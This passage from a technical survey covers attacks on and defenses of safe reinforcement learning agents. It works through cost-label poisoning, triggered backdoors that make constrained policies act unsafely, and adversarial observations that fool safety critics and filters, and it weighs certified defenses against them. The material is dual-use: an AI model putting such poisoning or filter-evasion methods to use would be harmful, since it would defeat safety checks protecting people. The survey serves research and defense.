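where c_I is the intrinsic cost and β its weight. The weight rises when the critic has underestimated the costs of recent episodes and falls when it has overestimated them. It also shrinks as training goes on, so that the critic can converge to the true cost.

On four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, each run with six random seeds, MICE reduced violations and kept the critic's average error close to zero. Its rewards were similar to those of the other methods. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered rewards, and the agent violated the constraint more often with 5 than with 3. Making a critic more pessimistic everywhere therefore doesn't reliably make the agent safer.

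Gao and colleagues prove that after each policy update the expected cost is at most

d − I + √(2φ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

where d is the limit, I the discounted total of the weighted intrinsic costs, φ the allowed size of the policy update, and ε_C the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. With their settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400 ε_C. If a step can cost at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so that term alone makes the bound useless once ε_C is above about 0.07, unless I is large. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' bound on the failure probability contains a term of the same form.

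Gao and colleagues assume that the environment supplies MICE with noise-free costs, but acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. A false cost label would affect both the critic's target and the memory of unsafe states.

### Avoiding too much caution

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative critics often raise or flatten their cost estimates over large areas, so the policy gets little information about which direction is safer. Their Uncertain Safety Critic adds more pessimism where the critic is uncertain, and doubles the extra weight where the estimated cost is above average. It measures uncertainty by how strongly a data point would change the critic's parameters. For the most uncertain points, it also creates artificial cost targets from similar points that the critic predicts with confidence.

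The table shows the average cost per episode, with the average reward in parentheses. The three critics are an ordinary safety critic, a conservative one and the new one.

| Task | Ordinary | Conservative | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.02 (6.60) | 1.03 (6.56) | 0.96 (6.55) |
| CarGoal2 | 5.65 (7.54) | 5.28 (8.65) | 5.05 (8.84) |
| CarButton1 | 5.96 (5.12) | 5.57 (5.48) | 6.01 (6.38) |
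| CarButton2 | 4.04 (2.48) | 6.49 (6.45) | 6.32 (7.69) |
| FetchReach | 3.18 (1.98) | 3.91 (−1.53) | 3.20 (3.92) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.32 (3.19) | 2.71 (4.13) | 0.20 (3.76) |

Bethell and colleagues report that their method reduces violations by about 40 percent. That figure comes from CarButton1 and compares the method with an agent that has no safety critic. The conservative critic had an even lower cost than the new method on that task. The new critic had a lower cost than the conservative one in five of the six tasks, but many of the differences are small compared with the standard deviations. Its clearest advantage is a higher reward at a similar cost, as in CarButton2. Bethell and colleagues also write that conservative critics lower costs further than ordinary ones, but in their table this is true of only two tasks.

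A comparison of each critic's map of dangerous areas with the true map in CarGoal2 found gradient errors of 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for the new critic. The conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, which suggests that it could distinguish them well but gave the policy poor directions for getting from one to the other.

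An accurate gradient could also help an attacker. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a poorly trained cost critic makes the Maximum Cost attack less effective, so an attacker might do more damage with access to a critic like Bethell and colleagues' than with access to a conservative one.

### Average error and worst-case error

Remedies that make a critic underestimate danger less often do not necessarily make it harder to deceive. They mainly reduce the average error on the states an agent visits, whereas an attacker looks for the worst error within the perturbation budget. Suppose a critic's estimates are off by 0.01 in 99.9 percent of visited states and 0.9 too low in the rest. Its average error is only 0.011. Without an attacker, the agent meets a badly misjudged state about once in a thousand steps, but an attacker who can make the current state look like one of those states can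 cause the large error at every step.

If the true state is s and the attacker shows the critic s̃, the amount by which the critic underestimates the cost of action a is

Q_C(s, a) − Q̂_C(s̃, a) = [Q_C(s, a) − Q_C(s̃, a)] + [Q_C(s̃, a) − Q̂_C(s̃, a)]

where Q_C is the true cost and Q̂_C the critic's estimate. The first bracket is the real difference in danger between the two states, and the second is the critic's own error in the state it is shown. Better training can reduce only the second, so even an exact critic would let the car 0.5 m from a wall drive on if its reading were 0.9 m.

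Deliberate overestimation helps if it exceeds the sum of the two bracketed terms for every observation the attacker could produce. The remedies don't ensure this, because they set the amount of overestimation from ordinary training data rather than from a perturbation budget.

Disagreement between critics doesn't reveal a false observation that looks normal. If the false observation puts a car 0.9 m from a wall, and all four critics in an ensemble were trained on many such cases, they will all rate driving on as safe. An ensemble can make the attack harder when the false observation is unlike the training data. If a filter uses the highest of the four estimates, the attacker has to bring all four below the threshold to hide a danger, though a single perturbation may do this if the critics have similar weaknesses. To cause a false alarm, the attacker only has to push one estimate above the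 threshold.

Ju and colleagues treat uncertainty and perturbations separately. They handle unfamiliar states by combining an ensemble into a cautious estimate, and they penalize the critic's gradient so that the critic is less sensitive to small changes in the state. Worst-case cost networks address the attacker's problem more directly by estimating the highest cost that any perturbation within the budget could cause.

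Gao, Guo, Bethell and their colleagues report no tests with deliberately falsified observations, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues include none in their main experiments. Bethell and colleagues leave adversarial environments to future work. The low costs reported in these papers under ordinary conditions are weak evidence of robustness to attack, because Liu and colleagues' attacks caused frequent violations by agents that otherwise had almost none. A direct test would attack agents trained with and without each remedy, using the same attack budget, and count both false alarms and missed dangers.

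## Poisoned cost signals and training data

Methods that counter underestimation still train the critic on recorded costs. If an attacker has falsified the records, the critic can fit its data perfectly and still rate dangerous actions as safe. The attacker needs no access to the agent after training, and one false record can change the critic's estimates for many states.

### How a false cost label spreads

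Suppose a robot is approaching an obstacle in state A, is close to it in B, and touches it in C, where the episode ends. The true cost is 1 in C and 0 in A and B. With γ = 0.9, a fully trained cost critic estimates 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. An attacker then changes the recorded cost in C to 0, and training continues on the altered data. For simplicity, each training pass replaces every estimate with its Bellman target, computed from the previous pass's estimates.

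| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After one pass | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| After two passes | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After three passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The critic now rates all three states as harmless, although the attacker changed only one label and the records for A and B are correct. Before the attack, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have intervened at A, but now it lets the robot hit the obstacle.

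Real datasets contain many visits to similar states, and the critic learns roughly the average over those visits. If the attacker erases the cost in 30 percent of visits to C, the estimates fall by 0.3 in C, 0.27 in B and 0.243 in A. If the robot only sometimes goes on to C, the error in the earlier states shrinks in proportion. Discounting gives little protection at usual settings such as γ = 0.99, where 90 percent of the error remains ten steps earlier. A neural network also spreads the error to states that resemble the falsified one.

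A reachability critic spreads false labels differently because it takes a minimum instead of a sum. Suppose the margins in A, B and C are 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, and the robot can't avoid C. The undiscounted value is −0.2 in all three states. If the attacker raises the recorded margin in C to 0.5, the value in A and B becomes 0.3, so both look safe. A false alarm spreads less easily, because marking a safe state as a failure lowers the value of an earlier state only if no available action avoids the marked state.

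### Effects on the multiplier and the policy

In PPO-Lagrangian, false costs also affect the multiplier λ. In the earlier drone example, an average cost of 33 raised λ from 4.0 to 4.4. If an attacker erases a third of the violations at random, the recorded average is 22, which is below the limit of 25, so λ falls to 3.85.

The critic's error adds to this. After training on the altered records, the critic's estimate of the cost advantage of flying to the crowded spot is about 0.93 instead of 1.4. The reward advantage is still 5.2. With true costs and the higher multiplier, the combined advantage was −0.96. It is now 5.2 − 3.85 × 0.93 = 1.6, so training encourages the dangerous flight.

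The multiplier stops changing when the recorded cost equals the limit d. If the attacker erases a share q of the violations and the limit constrains the agent, the true cost settles at d/(1 − q). With a limit of 25 and a third of violations erased, the true cost averages 37.5, while the recorded average is 25.

Random flips have a different effect from erased violations. Suppose each step's label, 0 or 1, flips with probability p. The average label for a step with true cost c becomes p + (1 − 2p)c. If episodes don't end early, a critic trained on these labels converges to

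p/(1 − γ) + (1 − 2p) Q_C(s, a)

The first term is a uniform error, so it cancels out of the cost advantage. With p = 0.2, every cost advantage shrinks to 60 percent of its true size, but the ranking of actions stays the same. Safe steps greatly outnumber violations, so most flips create false alarms, and the multiplier may even make the agent too cautious. In a 1,000-step episode with a true cost of 25, flipping 1 percent of labels raises the recorded cost to 34.5 on average.

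Flipping cost labels at random is a weaker attack than choosing which ones to flip. With the same number of changes, an attacker could erase only the costs that follow one maneuver, making that maneuver look safer than its alternatives.

### An experiment with flipped safety labels

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) report the closest measured case in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*. They train constrained agents on a fixed dataset in which a supervisor stopped each unsafe episode at its first violation. The only cost label is a 1 at the violation, so the critic gets little information about which earlier actions led to it.

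Gelo and colleagues' method trains a network to predict, after each step, whether the episode will end in a violation, and assigns each step a cost equal to the change in the prediction. If the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the costs are 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.3, and a correction of 0.1 at the last step brings the total to 1. They prove that the total always equals the recorded label, however poor the predictions are, so redistributing the costs does not change the solution to the constrained problem. The proof does not protect against poisoning, because when a label is false, the redistributed costs add up to the false label.

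Gelo and colleagues flipped the safety labels of a random 20 percent of 5,000 recorded episodes in a highway driving task. Unsafe episodes lost their label, and safe ones received a false stop at a random time. For comparison, they trained one agent on the original stop labels and another on costs from a classifier of dangerous steps. They tested each method with three random seeds and counted true violations over 1,000 episodes per seed. The false labels affected the violation rates of both alternatives more than that of the redistribution method, while rewards remained stable for all three. They attribute the difference to smoothing, since the prediction network averages over errors in individual labels.

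They call these labels adversarial, but an attacker who chose which ones to flip could do more damage. If a share u of the episodes is unsafe, randomly flipping 20 percent of the labels changes the recorded share to 0.2 + 0.6u, so a dataset that is half unsafe is still recorded as half unsafe. An attacker who used the same number of flips only on unsafe episodes would reduce the recorded share from 50 to 30 percent. This would affect the multiplier, because Gelo and colleagues update it from the average cost of a batch of recorded data. Smoothing may not help against chosen flips, because a prediction network would learn consistent false labels as a real pattern.

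### Corrupted critics in federated learning

*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* compares chosen with random falsification of rewards, rather than costs. In each of 200 rounds, every participant trains a policy and a critic for 50 steps, then the server averages the networks and sends the result back. The malicious participant has two critics. It trains a public one on false rewards and replaces it with the server's average at the start of each round. It keeps the private one, which guides the attack, from round to round, so its own value estimates stay accurate.

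With PPO, one malicious participant among three or four significantly lowered the shared policy's reward. Subtracting random amounts from the rewards had little effect. One likely reason is that random amounts unrelated to the agent's actions mostly cancel out of the advantages, as random cost flips do. The attack was also weaker when the malicious participant used a single critic for both purposes, so it relied partly on an accurate critic.

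The paper's defense has the server test each submitted policy and weight it by the reward it earns. This recovered part of the lost reward, but a simulated running robot remained vulnerable. In a constrained task, the same defense could give more weight to a policy that violates the constraint. If three honest policies each earn a reward of 100 and a fourth earns 120 by violating the constraint, the server would give the fourth a weight of 29 percent, compared with 25 percent under equal weighting. To prevent this, the server would also have to test for violations, using cost measurements that the participants can't alter.

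### When reward poisoning is cheap

Whether an attacker can efficiently impose a chosen policy also depends on the task. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear problems, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of the state and action. The attacker changes the rewards an agent receives while it learns. An attack is efficient if the total change grows more slowly than the number of episodes and the agent still follows the attacker's target policy in almost all of them.

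Their test looks for a false reward function that makes each target action strictly better than every alternative in all the states the target policy visits. The function must leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged and stay within a size limit. If such a function exists, an attack can succeed with little falsification, because the attacker falsifies rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy, and the agent does this less and less often. If none exists, the problem is "intrinsically robust": even a standard learning algorithm with no special defenses resists every attack that uses so little falsification.

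For example, suppose a one-step task has three actions (steering left, going straight and steering right), and the features of going straight are the average of the features of the other two. Any reward that is linear in the features then gives going straight the average of the rewards for left and right, which can't exceed both. No false linear reward can therefore make going straight the single best action.

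Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues applied the test to learned linear approximations of three control tasks. The attack achieved its target behavior in 97 to 100 percent of the cases that the test classified as vulnerable, and failed in 88 to 93 percent of those classified as robust.

The theorem covers a single reward and no constraint, so it has only limited application to cost signals. If λ is fixed at 4, the agent maximizes r − 4c, and lowering a recorded cost by 0.25 has the same effect as raising a reward by 1. The test could then apply to the combined signal if that signal is linear and the attacker can make the necessary changes by altering only costs.

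But λ usually changes during training in response to the falsified costs. When λ is zero, a false cost has no effect on the policy until the recorded total exceeds the limit. The attacker's goal may also be easier to reach, since any policy whose cost exceeds the limit will make the agent unsafe. A task that passes the robustness test for one target policy may therefore still be vulnerable to false costs.

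### Backdoors in constrained agents

An attacker who controls the whole training process doesn't need to falsify any costs. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, consider a user who outsources training or downloads a finished policy. The attacker trains the policy to stay within the cost limit until a trigger appears and to act unsafely when it does. Guo and colleagues credit Jiang and colleagues (2024) with the first backdoor for constrained agents, but note that it required a formal specification for each scenario.

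They define the two goals of the attack as follows:

- The backdoor is effective if the policy's average cost with the trigger is higher than its cost without the trigger and also above the limit.
- It is stealthy if the trigger doesn't lower the average reward and the policy stays within the cost limit when the trigger is absent.

This definition of stealthiness includes a condition on cost because a user may test the policy before deploying it. The definition for observation attacks has no such condition.

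PNAct is named for its positive and negative action samples, which come from two reference policies. The safe policy is trained under constraints, and the unsafe one is trained only to maximize reward. In normal states, training moves the new policy's action toward the safe policy's action and away from the unsafe policy's. When the trigger is present, training does the opposite.

PNAct also trains a reward critic and a cost critic, but on unaltered rewards and costs. It plants the backdoor in the policy, and the part of the training loss that shapes the policy's actions uses neither critic. The cost critic might reveal the backdoor, since it learns from the real violations in triggered episodes and may predict a higher cost when the trigger appears. An attacker could avoid this by withholding the critic.

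Guo and colleagues tested the attack on simulated robots that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The trigger is five vases arranged in a cross, so the attacker changes the environment without falsifying the sensor readings. The table gives the average cost per episode, against a limit of 25, for policies based on *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* and trained with the trigger in about one in ten episodes.

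| Task | Ordinary policy, no trigger | Ordinary policy, trigger | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal | 20.1 | 20.1 | 16.3 | 41.9 |
| PointGoal | 26.2 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 45.9 |
| AntGoal | 20.4 | 22.0 | 19.7 | 27.8 |

The vases hardly changed the ordinary policies' costs, so the increase in the last column comes from the backdoor rather than a harder task. The trigger also raised the backdoored policies' rewards, for example from 15.9 to 21.7 in PointGoal.

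The backdoor was both effective and stealthy in 40 of the 45 combinations of three tasks, three constrained algorithms and five trigger frequencies. Some of these results are too close to the threshold to be certain. One AntGoal policy counts as a success with a cost of 25.25, but the standard error over 100 episodes is about 3. The attack was weaker when the trigger appeared less often in training. With the algorithm in the table, the triggered cost in AntGoal fell from 37.3 when the trigger appeared about every five episodes to 22.3, which is within the limit, when it appeared about every 25.

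A safety filter that the user trained independently might stop this attack, because it would receive true observations of the hazards and its critic would not have learned the backdoor. The attacker would then need a second backdoor that makes the filter's critic underestimate danger when the trigger appears.

### Certifying actions by majority vote

Certified defenses against poisoning limit how much an attacker can achieve by changing a given amount of training data. They don't apply to an attacker like the one in PNAct, who also controls the training algorithm.

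*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides a dataset of recorded episodes into parts and trains a separate policy on each. A fixed rule assigns each episode to a part based only on that episode's content, so adding or removing one episode affects only one part and one policy. At run time, the agent takes the action that gets the most votes from the policies.

Suppose 50 policies vote on what a car should do, and 31 choose to brake, 15 to drive on and 4 to turn. An attacker who adds or removes K episodes can change at most K votes. Switching one vote from braking to driving on reduces braking's lead of 16 by 2. With K = 7 the lead is still at least 2, so the car is certain to brake, but with K = 8 there may be a tie. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts of the training data.

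Two variants add up the votes from several recent states. This made the certificates stronger in the Atari game Freeway, where the best action seldom changes from one step to the next. Voting on the current state alone was often better in the Atari game Breakout and in a highway driving task.

COPA also certifies a lower bound on total reward. For a given K, it works out which actions the vote could produce in each state, follows every resulting sequence of actions, and takes the lowest total. This requires a deterministic environment and a finite set of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with episode length.

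Neither certificate limits cost. The action certificate proves that poisoning can't change the agent's choice in a given state, not that the choice is safe. If the policies trained on clean data vote to drive on when the car should stop, the certificate guarantees that the car drives on. The reward certificate doesn't rule out violations either, because agents that break their constraints often earn more reward. If the true cost of every state were known, the same search could record the highest total cost instead of the lowest total reward, but Wu and colleagues don't do this.

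Voting would also suit a safety filter, which only has to choose between allowing and blocking an action. If a developer trained 50 critics on separate parts of the data and 40 of them voted to block an action, up to 14 added or removed episodes could not reverse the decision. But each critic would learn from only a fiftieth of the data. With 5,000 episodes, each would get about 100, and few of those may contain the violation the critic needs to recognize.

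### Certifying returns with noisy training

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy, a technique developed to keep a trained model from revealing individual records. The method adds random noise during training, so that changing a few records has little effect on the probability of obtaining any particular policy. If an attacker changes up to r records, the probability of any set of outcomes becomes at most e^η times its original value, plus a small constant δ. η decreases with more noise and increases with r.

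If total reward always lies between 0 and b, the expected reward of a policy π̃ trained on poisoned data satisfies

J_R(π̃) ≥ e^(−η) (J_R(π) − bδ)

where π is the policy trained on clean data. With a clean reward of 80, b = 100, η = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, poisoning can't reduce the expected reward below 48.5. The calculation also works for random environments and continuous actions, which COPA's reward certificate can't handle.

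To certify individual actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and estimate how often the policies choose each action. If one action leads by enough, the limited change in probabilities that poisoning can cause won't overturn its lead. They tested both kinds of certificate on Atari games. The noise reduces performance, so they compared their method with COPA at noise levels where the two earned similar rewards. In Freeway, their method certified actions against an average of 58.7 poisoned episodes, compared with 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout, the averages were 7.6 and 6.6.

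They also report that an attacker could poison up to 7.17 percent of the episodes in Freeway without reducing the certified reward by more than half, compared with 0.008 percent for COPA. This comparison exaggerates the improvement. The new method's dataset had 976 episodes, and 0.008 percent of that is less than a tenth of an episode, so COPA's percentage must refer to a much larger dataset. The guarantees also differ, since COPA's limit applies to a particular run and the new one to an average over random training and random environments.

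Liu and colleagues state their guarantee for reward only, but the lemma behind it also gives an upper limit. Applied to cost, with b now the largest possible total cost, it would be

J_C(π̃) ≤ e^η J_C(π) + bδ

If the clean policy has an average cost of 20 and the maximum is 200, the same η and δ give a limit of 33.2. Guaranteeing an average cost of at most 25 after poisoning would require a clean policy with an average of about 15 or less. The bound would hold only if every part of training that uses the data, including the critics and the multiplier, met the privacy condition. The developer would also need trustworthy labels to measure the clean policy's cost. The bound applies to the average over possible training runs, so the deployed policy could still exceed it.

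### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, certify the training data instead of the policy. Their method has four steps:

1. A network learns a safety score from comparisons in which a labeler says which of two short clips is safer.
2. The method scores every recorded episode and ranks them all.
3. The labeler judges 200 randomly drawn episodes, saying only whether each exceeded the cost limit. The method uses these judgments to choose how many of the top-ranked episodes to keep.
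4. A policy learns to imitate the episodes that remain.

At the settings used in the main experiments, the method has at most a 10 percent chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25 percent of episodes are unsafe. It first tests the top 15 percent of episodes, which include about 30 of the 200 judged episodes. It certifies this selection if at most 4 of those 30 are unsafe, because a selection that was more than 25 percent unsafe would have less than a 10 percent chance of producing 4 or fewer. It then tests larger selections until one fails. If the first selection fails, the method issues no certificate.

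The method issued a certificate for 4 of 15 benchmark tasks. In experiments, the policies trained on those selections all stayed within their cost limits, though the guarantee does not cover this result. In a swimming task, only 14.5 percent of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a limit of 20.

Corrupting some labels can break the guarantee, but false comparisons can't, because the proof holds for any score fixed before the random draw. A bad score only makes a certificate harder to obtain. In Haroon and Fleming's tests, noisy comparisons made the selection less accurate but never led to a false certificate. For critics learned from human preferences, the share of false labels needed to corrupt the critic may differ from the share needed to corrupt the policy, because critic accuracy can be a poor predictor of policy safety.

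The proof does, however, assume that the 200 judgments are true. If 30 percent of the top-ranked episodes are unsafe, about 9 of the 30 judged ones will be. An attacker who can see the sample and mark five of those nine as safe falsifies only 2.5 percent of the 200 judgments and leaves four marked unsafe, which is few enough for a certificate. If the attacker instead falsified labels throughout the dataset before the sample was drawn, the certificate bounds only the share of episodes labeled unsafe, and the true share may be much higher.

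A developer who can limit the number of false judgments could repair the guarantee by adding that limit to the number of recorded unsafe episodes before each test. If at most two of the 200 judgments can be false, the first selection would pass with at most two recorded unsafe episodes out of 30 instead of four, so the method would issue fewer certificates.

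## Whether the critic is a weaker point than the policy

An attacker can make a constrained agent cause harm through its critic or its policy, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides about which needs more protection. The experiments mostly address the narrower question of how much a critic helps someone attack the policy.

### Arguments that the critic is weaker

A safety filter turns the critic's estimate into a yes-or-no decision. In Rober and colleagues' filter, worst-case safety values of 0.01 and 2 have the same effect, so an attacker only has to change the value's sign. Errors in a policy's output usually have more gradual effects. For example, a small steering error moves a car only slightly off course.

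*Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) calls filters "prime targets for cyber attacks" because they are the last layer before a command takes effect. Its attacker sends false measurements that make the filter let dangerous commands through. The attacker doesn't know the system's equations of motion, the set of states the filter treats as safe, or the settings of its state estimator. The paper concerns filters from control theory, but a filter with a learned critic is also the last layer before a command takes effect.

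Critics may also have too few examples of violations to learn from. In the Car-Run task, Fan and colleagues found violations in only 0.04 to 0.06 percent of the steps they held out for testing. At that rate, 6,000 steps would contain about three violations. A cost critic trained on such data could output almost zero everywhere and still have a tiny average error, whereas the policy gets a useful reward signal from every step. This difference is smaller for a critic that trains alongside the policy, because early versions of the policy break the constraint more often.

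A third argument is that an attacker can use the critic to find which mistakes have a high safety cost. Liu and colleagues found that attacks designed for ordinary agents don't always work on constrained ones, so they proposed the Maximum Cost and Maximum Reward attacks.

### Arguments that it is not

Many deployed agents have no critic to attack, because only training requires one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* lists this among the drawbacks of critic-guided attacks. It also says their strength depends heavily on the critic's quality. The attacks fail if the critic is poorly trained, if its output changes erratically with small changes in the action, or if its gradient gives no usable direction.

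Its experiments with simulated robots show that a critic can badly misdirect an attacker. A humanoid earned an average reward of 5,271 without an attack and 5,495 under an attack guided by the critic from its own training. An attack guided by a newly trained critic reduced the reward to 1,036. For a one-legged hopper, the reward was 3,168 without an attack, 1,799 with the original critic and 779 with the new one. An attack that used no critic and only changed the action as much as possible reduced the hopper's reward to 1,505, which was lower than with the original critic.

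These critics differ in type as well as quality. The old one was a state-value critic V(s), which can't score the policy's response in the true state. The new one was an action-value critic, which can score it, and its training also penalized sharp changes in value for small changes in action. The experiments therefore show that a critic can be a bad guide, but not how much of the problem comes from poor learning and how much from using the wrong kind of critic.

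Nguyen and colleagues come closest to comparing the critic and the policy directly. Attacks guided by a retrained critic did the most damage, followed by attacks guided by the agent's original critic, attacks guided by the policy alone, and random noise. But their agents had a reward and no safety constraint, and all four attacks changed the policy's observation. The ranking therefore compares sources of guidance for the attacker and doesn't measure how easily a critic itself can be deceived.

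Scarce data on violations can therefore support either side. A critic trained on almost no violations may be easy to fool when used in a filter, but it may also be nearly useless for planning an attack on the policy.

### An attack that learns danger from safe behavior

The main evidence on this question comes from the attack by Fan and colleagues, which needs neither the target's critic nor its policy. From 20 recordings of safe behavior and an environment for the same task, the attacker trains three models:

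1. A constraint score rates how dangerous an observation looks. Its training target is −1 for observations from the safe recordings and +1 for observations that the attacker's own agent visits.
2. That agent learns the task from its reward while treating positive scores as a cost. It later serves as a surrogate, a stand-in for the target's policy.
3. A dynamics model learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and an action.

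The idea is that an agent that pursues reward without knowing the safety rule will visit states that safe agents avoid. The score uses no true safety labels, so it may also flag states that are unusual but safe.

During the attack, these models work in sequence. Let o be the true observation, δ the change to it, π_s the surrogate, f the dynamics model and ĉ the constraint score. The attacker solves

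maximize ĉ( f(o, π_s(o + δ)) ) over all δ within the budget ε

Suppose a car is at lateral position 5.9 and the safe region ends at 6. One false observation makes the surrogate steer outward, so the dynamics model predicts a position of 6.1, which scores 0.8. Another leads to a predicted position of 5.7, which scores −0.6. The attacker sends the first observation to the real policy, and the attack works if that policy reacts roughly as the surrogate did.

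The constraint score rates one predicted observation and doesn't add up future costs, so it isn't a safety critic. Training the surrogate does produce a cost critic, but the attack doesn't use it.

### Results in simulation

Fan and colleagues tested the attack in 15 conditions, five tasks with three budgets each. In 12 of them, it caused more cost than two kinds of random noise, the only baselines with the same access. This mainly shows that the attack works. In seven of those 12, it also caused more cost than both the Maximum Cost and Maximum Reward attacks, which could use the target's critics. In the other eight of the 15 conditions, at least one critic-guided attack did as well or better.

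Three of the seven wins came from the driving simulator, where the deployed controller included a speed filter that the critic-guided attacks did not account for. The other tasks produced four wins in 12 conditions. Each task also had only one target policy, so the 15 conditions are not independent tests. The results show that an attacker can often do without the target's critic, but not that the critic is generally a poor guide.

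Fan and colleagues also measured how much the constraint score contributed to the attack. They retrained the score on randomly shuffled labels, so that it no longer distinguished safe behavior from the attacker's own, and ran both versions of the attack with the target policy's gradients instead of the surrogate's. The table gives the average cost per episode at ε = 0.10. The last row, from their main experiments, shows the effect of keeping the learned score but using the surrogate's gradients.

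| | Car-Circle | Car-Run | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Shuffled score, target's gradients | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Learned score, target's gradients | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |
| Learned score, surrogate's gradients | 96.8 | 58.5 | 43.2 | 65.6 |

In three of the four tasks, shuffling the score reduced the cost more than removing access to the target's gradients did, so knowing which states are dangerous helped the attacker more than access to the policy. In Drone-Run, the surrogate was a poor substitute, and the full attack did less damage than noise. These numbers are approximate because the last row averages 50 episodes and the others average 20.

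The attacker also needs examples of risky behavior to compare with the safe recordings. Simpler scores that measured only an observation's distance from the safe recordings did worse in nine of 12 conditions. Some Car-Run controllers rarely committed violations, and the method failed when it used their own recordings. It worked with recordings from a different controller, raising one target's cost from 4.9 to 102.4.

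### The test on a physical robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track in segments of 300 steps. Its PPO-Lagrangian policy controlled throttle and steering. The cost in the table is the percentage of a segment's steps in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit. If the robot left the track, the segment ended and the remaining steps also counted toward the cost. The budget was ε = 0.1.

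| Attack | Source of gradients | Off-track exits | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Largest change in action | Surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Largest change in action probabilities | Surrogate | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Learned constraint score | Surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Cost critic | Target's cost critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
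| Largest change in action | Target's policy | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Learned constraint score | Target's policy | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

The attack that used the target's cost critic forced the robot off the track in only three of ten segments, fewer than any other attack except random noise. Fan and colleagues explain that the critic was "nearly flat" within the budget, so its gradient gave the attack little guidance, and that following the gradient mainly reduced the throttle.

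The kind of critic may also explain this result. The robot's training had produced only a state-value critic, so Fan and colleagues couldn't use the action-value attacks from their simulations. Suppose the robot is driving at 0.34 m/s and the limit is 0.36. A false observation of 0.38 m/s raises the critic's estimate, because that speed would break the limit. But the policy would sensibly respond by slowing down, which makes the real robot safer. The reduced throttle fits this explanation, and the failed attack on the humanoid used a state-value critic in the same way.

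The critic also measured something different from what the test counted. The training cost covered speeding, while the reward included a penalty for leaving the track. Leaving the track ends the segment, so speeding adds no further cost. Training on this cost would not teach a critic to give a high estimate for a state because it leads off the track, and might even teach it to give a low one.

The samples were small, and Fan and colleagues pooled them from four sessions without interleaving the attacks. The gap between 3 exits in 10 and 17 in 19 is too large to attribute to chance alone, although differences between sessions could have contributed. The result of 5 exits in 5 is much less precise, because an attack that caused an exit in only 55 percent of segments would produce it about one time in 20.

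With the policy's own gradients, the attack that only tried to change the action did as well as the one that used the constraint score. With the less accurate surrogate, the score made a large difference. On a narrow track, almost any large steering error may cause an exit, so an attacker who can control the robot's errors precisely has little need to know which ones are dangerous.

Every attack in this experiment altered the policy's input. The robot had no safety filter, so the weak result for the cost critic is not evidence that a critic in a filter would be robust to attack.

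### Attacks built from written safety rules

An attacker who knows the safety rule can use it in place of a critic. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) writes such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on measurements over time. For example, a rule might require a robot to always stay more than 0.2 m from any hazard. The rule's robustness value is the smallest margin by which the robot satisfies it. If the distances to the nearest hazard over three steps are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 m, the robustness is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A negative value means the robot violated the rule.

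Their strongest attacker knows the rule, the policy and how the system moves. It finds the action that would reduce the safety margin most at the next step, then searches for a false observation that brings the policy's action as close as possible to that target. An attacker who knows only the rule trains one agent to violate it, which supplies the target actions, and another to stand in for the policy.

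Jiang and colleagues compared both versions with a Maximum Cost attack whose critic the attacker had trained independently. They made 32 comparisons, across four constrained algorithms, two tasks and four budgets. In 31 of them, the critic-guided attack caused a higher violation rate than the attacker who knew only the rule did. Against PPO-Lagrangian in a driving task with ε = 0.10, for example, the rates were 47.5 and 19.4 percent. The strongest attacker beat the critic-guided one in 30 of the 32, but it could also use the policy's gradients, so the rule alone doesn't explain its advantage.

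When neither attacker had access to the target's networks, a trained critic was thus a much better guide than the written rule, possibly because the rule-based attacker chooses its target action without considering the budget. The closest action it can cause may not be very dangerous, whereas the attacker using the critic compares the actions it can cause.

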